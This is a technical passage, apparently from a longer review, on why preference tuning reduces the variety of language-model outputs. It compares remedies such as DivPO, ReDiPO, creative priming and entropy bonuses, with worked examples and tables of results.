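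Albalak and colleagues argue that reinforcing any novel response makes it more common and therefore less novel. Their method, creative priming, leaves the model that writes the responses unchanged and trains a second model to write a short hint for each request. The second model is rewarded for the quality and variety of the resulting responses and for how far they deviate from the original model's usual output. Out of 64 responses, creative priming produced 22.8 distinct ones that passed thresholds for both quality and deviation, compared with 16.4 for DARLING with an added deviation reward and 7.6 for the quality-times-distance method with the same addition.

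Part of this advantage comes from the test, because creative priming gave the writer a new hint for each of the 64 attempts, while the other models saw the same request every time. But hints from an untrained model produced only 4.5 qualifying answers, so the training mattered too. The hints also worked with models that had no part in the training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 2.8 distinct answers to 28.5 with no loss of judged quality.

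All of these methods need more computation than ordinary preference tuning. DivPO's keyword experiment generated 100 responses for each of 5,000 prompts, or half a million responses for 5,000 preference pairs if each prompt supplied one pair. Creative priming generates 64 responses per prompt during training, eight for each of eight hints, and adds an extra step whenever someone uses the model. Comparing responses with embeddings takes little computation, because software embeds each response once and the rest is arithmetic. A classifier or judge that reads two responses at a time must check 28 pairs in a group of eight and 2,016 in a group of 64.

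## Whether better data is enough if the training objective stays the same

Can a team get varied answers by improving only its preference data, if it keeps the usual KL-penalised objective, or the DPO loss that shares its optimum, and leaves β at its usual value?

New labels, new candidates and new rules for choosing pairs all leave the loss unchanged, so DivPO, which changes how pairs are chosen, counts as a change to the data. Rewards computed over a set of responses change the objective, because each response's reward depends on what else the model wrote. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, for example, adds the determinant of a group's similarity matrix to the reward. Loss weights also change the objective, but the distinction is less clear because a team could imitate fixed weights by copying rows of data. Giving a pair a weight of 3 has the same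 effect as entering it three times.

### The case for data

Zhang and colleagues argue that biased labels can cause collapse even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. In their formula, γ = 1 + α/β, removing the bias makes α zero and γ 1, so equally good jokes keep their original probabilities. If raters favour less typical responses, α is negative and γ falls below 1, which flattens the distribution.

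The three coffee jokes from earlier have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At γ = 0.5, the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to the square roots of these, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. Dividing by their total gives 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. The table shows other values of α with β at 0.1. The third column is the share of raters who would pick joke C, the least typical, over joke A.

| α | γ | Raters who pick C over A | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
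|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7 | 36.6% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| −0.05 | 0.5 | 51.1% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 52.3% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −0.2 | −1 | 54.6% | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| −0.6 | −5 | 63.4% | 0.009 | 0.115 | 0.876 |

Better labels restore variety here, but the margin for error is small. The model tells all three jokes equally often if 52.3% of raters pick C over A. At 54.6%, C is the most common joke, and at 63.4%, the model repeats C in place of the joke it used to repeat. Measuring one pair to within 2.3 percentage points takes about 1,800 judgments, though a reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs.

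The argument also assumes that the jokes have equal merit. Zhang and colleagues note that approximate equality is enough, but with β at 0.1 the merits have to be close. A difference of 0.1 in merit would shift the vote only from 50% to 52.5%, but at the optimum it would multiply the better joke's odds by 2.7.

### From a split vote to a share of the output

The case against relying on data starts from raters with no bias at all. Suppose 60% of them prefer joke A to joke B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Putting this gap into the optimum gives

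odds of A after tuning = odds of A before tuning × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

If the starting model produces the two jokes equally often, the tuned model produces A 60% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. The table includes two other starting points.

| A's share before tuning | After tuning, β = 1 | After tuning, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

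More raters would not help, because the data already record the 60–40 split correctly. Training with a small β makes the model favor the majority's choice almost every time, even when the majority is modest. With a β of 1, the result depends heavily on the starting model.

But 60% may not be the right target. If each person likes only one of the two jokes, a model that always tells A pleases 60% of people who ask once. A model that matches the vote by telling A 60% of the time pleases 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, so always telling A is better for single requests. The case for variety depends on people who ask more than once, on the effect of millions of people receiving the same joke, or on a belief that the minority deserves a share of the output.

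### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse the case where the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Even at β = 1, the tuned model reproduces the vote only if the starting model gives every response the same probability, as in the middle row of the table. Otherwise its output is skewed toward the responses the starting model already gave more often. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the starting model almost never gives one of two responses, and the tuned model almost never gives it either, however many people prefer it.

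They found that the extreme case was common. When they had Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B generate two responses to a prompt, the starting model usually gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the text grows.

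This finding is about the probabilities of individual texts, which can differ greatly even when the model writes about their subjects equally often. A particular 300-word story about a lighthouse may be a million times less probable than a particular 50-word story about a bear, although the model chooses lighthouses as often as bears. The measurement therefore doesn't show how much variety a user would lose.

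Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty. They look for a bonus R(π) that makes the optimum match the reward model's preferences exactly. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the condition

R(π) + π × R′(π) = −log π + a constant

and the solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The new objective is

maximise the average of r(x, y) − log π(y | x)

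The average of −log π is the entropy of the model's outputs, so the bonus rewards spreading them out. The formula no longer includes the starting model or a β to tune. In the example above, the model would tell A 60% of the time, whatever the starting model. Xiao and colleagues want this only for prompts without a single correct answer, since matching a split vote on a factual question would mean giving the wrong answer some of the time.

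The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the global optimum. Neither is true of a real network, but the standard formula relies on the same assumptions, so they are no reason to prefer one objective over the other. A more serious assumption is that the reward model scores every possible text sensibly. Most strings of tokens are nonsense, and without a starting model to rule them out, even a small probability for each adds up. OPT-1.3B's perplexity rose to 2,344 under the new objective, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty, and its text no longer read like natural language. The difference was smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 compared with 5.48.

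Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the starting model meets a set threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. This fixed the fluency problem and shrank the gap between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. However, an unusual joke may fall below the threshold along with the nonsense.

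Closer matching did not increase variety. In the Llama run behind the 29% figure, entropy, the paper's measure of diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The two values are not strictly comparable, because the average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Matching will also probably add little variety in ideas, because ideas with more good wordings get more of the output. Suppose raters like the mugging pun and the cold brew joke equally, but the pun has nine good wordings and the cold brew joke has one. Matching gives each of the ten texts 10% of the output, so the model tells the pun 90% of the time.

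### Whether KL-regularised training is designed to collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, the training objective's best solution concentrates on a few answers, even with unlimited computing power and good data.

The paper's first point is the amplification described above. If two responses start with equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with a β of 0.001, which the paper describes as common, the higher-reward response becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other.

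Their second point is that when responses have equal rewards, tuning leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged at every value of β, so a rare response never becomes more likely relative to an equally good common one. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they define a varied solution as one that gives every high-reward response a high probability. By that standard, the base model's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 already fall somewhat short. But two requests to that model still produce different jokes 62% of the time, and tuning with equal rewards would preserve that rate. This half of the argument therefore shows that the objective won't add variety, but not that it removes any.

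Changing the type of KL penalty does not solve the problem. Many researchers expect forward KL, which averages over the starting model's responses instead of the tuned model's, to preserve more variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues show that either type can produce a varied or a narrow solution, depending mainly on the penalty's weight (β), the rewards and the starting probabilities. The title overstates this result, and the abstract of the conference version limits the claim to settings such as a low β or equal rewards for all correct answers.

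The third point is a condition for balance. Two responses end up equally likely when

reward of C − reward of A = β × log(starting probability of A / starting probability of C)

For the coffee jokes with β at 0.1, C needs a reward 0.092 higher than A's, which corresponds to the 52.3% vote in the earlier table. Both sides of the dispute are therefore using the same formula, and the practical question is whether human raters can supply a correction that precise.

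GX-Chen and colleagues use software to add a bonus for good responses that the model was less likely to give. Their method leaves rewards below a quality threshold unchanged. Above the threshold, each response gets the reward of the most probable good response, plus β times the log of the ratio between that response's starting probability and its own. With three equally good jokes, B gains 0.051 and C gains 0.092 because they start out less probable than A, and the optimal model produces all three equally often. The method keeps the KL penalty, and they report better quality and more diversity in both language models and models that generate molecules.

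Human votes could hardly make two long texts equally likely when the original model favours one of them. If two 500-token stories differ in average log-likelihood by 0.1 per token, they differ by 50 in total. With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1, the less probable story would need a reward 5 points higher to be equally likely, which means winning 99.3% of votes against the other. Raters can still shift a model towards less common kinds of story.

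Other researchers change the penalty itself. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* splits the KL penalty into an entropy term, which rewards spread, and a cross-entropy term, which rewards staying close to the starting model. If the entropy term has weight a and the cross-entropy term has weight b, the same algebra as before gives

π_tuned ∝ π_ref^((b + α)/a) × exp(r_true / a)

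With a and b both equal to β, this is the familiar formula. Suppose a team raises a to 1, leaves b at 0.1 and keeps biased raters with α at 0.6. The exponent falls from 7 to 0.7, and the three jokes get 45%, 31% and 24% of the output. Changing the objective can therefore compensate for biased data, but it also makes merit count for less. One extra point of merit now multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 instead of 22,000, so mediocre responses would appear much more often.

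*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which trains the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Given two possible jokes with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, the model would tell the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. The KL penalty no longer has to prevent collapse and only sets how close the model stays to its starting point.

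### Which training stage loses the variety

All of these formulas describe an optimum that real training may never reach. Measuring variety after each stage of training is more direct. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (April 2026), using the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage. The Think version learned to write out its reasoning before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. The RL-Zero versions skipped fine-tuning and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

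The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code and stories, and measured the average embedding distance between the responses. The table shows how many percentage points of the base model's diversity each stage removed or added.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
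| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three methods in the same order, so Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the training data. Think's fine-tuning examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from several sources. DPO may also have removed less diversity from Think because less was left, but that is not the whole explanation, since it also removed a smaller share of what remained (11%, compared with 37% for Instruct).

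This is not a controlled test of the data, because the two versions also used different preference pairs and Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost diversity. That fine-tuning recovered a median of 40% of the diversity lost up to that point, which suggests that broader examples can partly reverse a collapse.

Some of the lost diversity was undesirable. On a benchmark of short programming problems, only 38% of the drop remained when the researchers compared correct answers alone, so most of the drop came from eliminating errors. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop remained. For stories, the effective number of distinct responses fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both Think and Instruct, but a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the variety, but the judge preferred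 its stories only about half the time.

Diversity rose slightly in Think's last stage, even though that stage maximised reward with no KL penalty, which in theory should end with a single top-scoring response. But the stage used rewards for answers that software can check, so we can't tell from this result how a reward for stories would affect diversity.

Studies disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that nearly all of the drop in surprise in their short stories came before DPO. Preference tuning under a standard objective doesn't always reduce variety. When Jain and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further on preferences, the number of meaningfully different responses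 held steady and sometimes rose. Answers also became less consistent on questions with one correct answer, where variety was unwelcome. In DARLING's tests, ordinary GRPO had sharply reduced the same model's variety, so the result must depend on the prompts, the training or the definition of "different".

Models lose variety at different stages of training, so a team should measure its own checkpoints before paying for new preference data. In some cases, it may even find the source of the loss. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data.

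### Changing what the model imitates

Two studies from 2026 address the loss of variety in fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples and no rater chooses between responses. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, first measured the problem in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote stories, and a model judge labelled each one for eight features, such as genre, location and the main character's name. Stories became more varied with model size in the base models but less varied in the tuned ones. In the researchers' own fine-tuning runs, variety also fell as the model fitted the examples more closely and as the number of examples grew.

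Their remedy, which appeared in May 2026, separates what a text is about from how it is written.

1. During pretraining, each document comes with a list of tags for its topic, field, main action and named entities. The model learns to write the tags first and then the text.
2. During fine-tuning, each example has a prompt, tags and a response. The loss ignores the tags, so the model learns how to respond to a given set of tags without learning which tags the examples favour.
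3. When a user makes a request, the model writes a set of tags, which still draw on the breadth of its pretraining, and then a response that fits them.

On the story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in diversity between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. But the method changes much more than the data. It needs tagged documents from pretraining onwards, and it removes part of each example from the loss. The annotations also describe content, so the result is not evidence about raters' labels.

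*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) applies a similar idea to preference tuning. A language model adds keywords to every response in a preference dataset, and Qwen-2.5-7B then goes through ordinary fine-tuning and DPO on the expanded text. The tuned model writes keywords before each reply, so a developer can sample the keywords at a higher temperature than the reply. This method keeps the DPO loss the same and changes only the text in the preference pairs.

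Skobelev, Fithian and Han (September 2026) tested plain fine-tuning, with no change to its loss, in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measured how often two of a model's responses to the same prompt coincide, and divided this by the rate in the human data. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices.

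Four small Gemma and Qwen models were fine-tuned on answers from three large social surveys. Three of them started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough examples all four came close to 1. A second test used human solutions to programming problems and measured how similar their structure was. The models started between 0.74 and 1.64, and those below 1 were more varied than the human programmers. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both above and below.

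This result can be reconciled with the finding by Springer and colleagues that more examples reduce variety. The more closely a model imitates its examples, the closer its variety comes to theirs. That variety is high in a survey of the public and low in text from a few language models.

Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the model's and the target's coincidence rates is at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. A divergence of 0.01, for example, limits the gap to 0.1. This guarantee is useful for short survey answers but not for stories, because a divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens. Once the total exceeds 1, the limit is meaningless, since two coincidence rates can't differ by more than 1.

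These experiments changed only the data, but they used plain fine-tuning, whose loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of the examples. A preference loss has a different optimum. Skobelev and colleagues note that the effects of typicality bias and the KL-regularised objective persist as preference data grows, so the success of plain fine-tuning doesn't settle whether better data is enough for preference tuning.

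### A DPO recipe that changes only the pairs

*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) most directly tests whether better data is enough. Its method, ReDiPO, uses the standard DPO loss and changes only how the preference pairs are built.

1. The base model and its tuned counterpart each write 16 responses to a prompt.
2. The tuned model rewrites the base model's responses in its own style, keeping the subject of each.
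3. A model judge removes unsafe responses, and a reward model removes those that score well below the tuned model's average.
4. Software scores each remaining response by its embedding distance from the most similar other response to that prompt.
5. Two responses can form a pair only if their reward scores are close. The more distinctive one becomes the preferred response.
6. Only the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in distinctiveness go into training.

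The main objection to base-model candidates is that they are poorly written. The rewriting step addresses this, but it doesn't always keep the idea. One of the researchers checked 30 rewrites per model and found the topic at least partly intact in 93% for OLMo-3, 87% for Llama and 70% for Qwen.

Samuel and colleagues took 5,535 prompts from a public dataset, most of which had many acceptable answers. For ordinary DPO, they paired responses whose rewards differed widely. The table shows the number of distinct answers in ten attempts on NoveltyBench.

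| | Base model | Tuned model | Ordinary DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO recovered 55% to 72% of the gap between the tuned and base models. When asked to invent a monster for a game set underground, the original Qwen model described a translucent child spirit in all ten attempts. After ReDiPO, it gave ten different kinds of monster, including a spider with a stone body and a watcher made of broken glass.

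Losses in other skills were small but varied by model. Llama's accuracy on instructions with checkable requirements fell from 74% to 68%, and Qwen's conversation score fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10. OLMo-3 held steady or improved slightly on both. All three models complied with somewhat fewer harmful requests than before, though the differences are within the margins of error.

OLMo-3 gave 5.57 distinct answers before training and only 5.76 after training on filtered candidates paired at random. Without the rewriting step, it gave 6.64. Showing the model unusual responses was therefore not enough, and most of the gain came from consistently labelling the more distinctive response as the winner. DivPO, which Lanchantin and colleagues had found to raise diversity on simpler tasks, pairs a good response with a poor one, so its labels also reflect a difference in quality. That may be why it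 did not raise diversity here.

Samuel and colleagues also compared ReDiPO with the weighted DPO loss of Chung and colleagues, using story prompts and Qwen3-4B. The model trained with the weighted loss gave more distinct answers (6.83 versus 5.88) but scored far lower on conversation (5.29 versus 7.38) and complied with 30% of harmful requests, compared with 7.5% for the ReDiPO model. The weighted-loss model trained on human-written stories and the ReDiPO model on filtered model responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

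In these results, data alone can recover much of the lost variety under an unchanged loss, at least in models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and by this one measure. The results don't refute the argument about the optimum. In ReDiPO's pairs, the more distinctive response is always the preferred one, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the model favours it more. Minimising that loss completely would produce a model that repeats whichever response was most isolated in the training pool. The recipe works because training stops long before that point, so a team that copied it would have to count distinct answers during training.

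All of these pairs were labelled automatically, using embeddings to identify the more distinctive response and a reward model to identify responses of equal quality. Human raters could make both judgments, but they would need pairs of similar quality and a direct question about which response differs more from the model's usual answers.

### What preference data cannot reach

If fine-tuning has already reduced the variety of a model's outputs, unbiased preference data will only preserve what remains. In the Olmo 3 measurements, even a DPO stage that removed no variety would have left Think with 38% of the base model's diversity and Instruct with 62%.

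Restoring responses that fine-tuning has made rare requires labels that favour them. Suppose fine-tuning has left joke A with a probability of 0.97 and joke C with 0.0016. If raters are indifferent between them, further tuning keeps that ratio. To bring back the base model's 5 to 2 ratio of A to C, with β at 0.1, about 63% of raters would have to pick C over A. Asking raters about originality can achieve this, but only if they are shown joke C, and even a pool of 128 candidates from the narrowed model has only an 18% chance of containing it. The candidates would therefore have to come from the base model, as in ReDiPO, or from people.

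Some kinds of sameness may survive even training meant to preserve diversity. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined the emotional arcs and openings of stories. Variety in both collapsed even in a model trained with such methods. Samuel and colleagues counted distinct answers to short requests and did not test long fiction, so their results don't rule out ten stories that have different monsters but open the same way and follow the same arc. Software that compares embeddings may miss these similarities, so a team would have to show raters several stories together and ask specifically about openings and plots.
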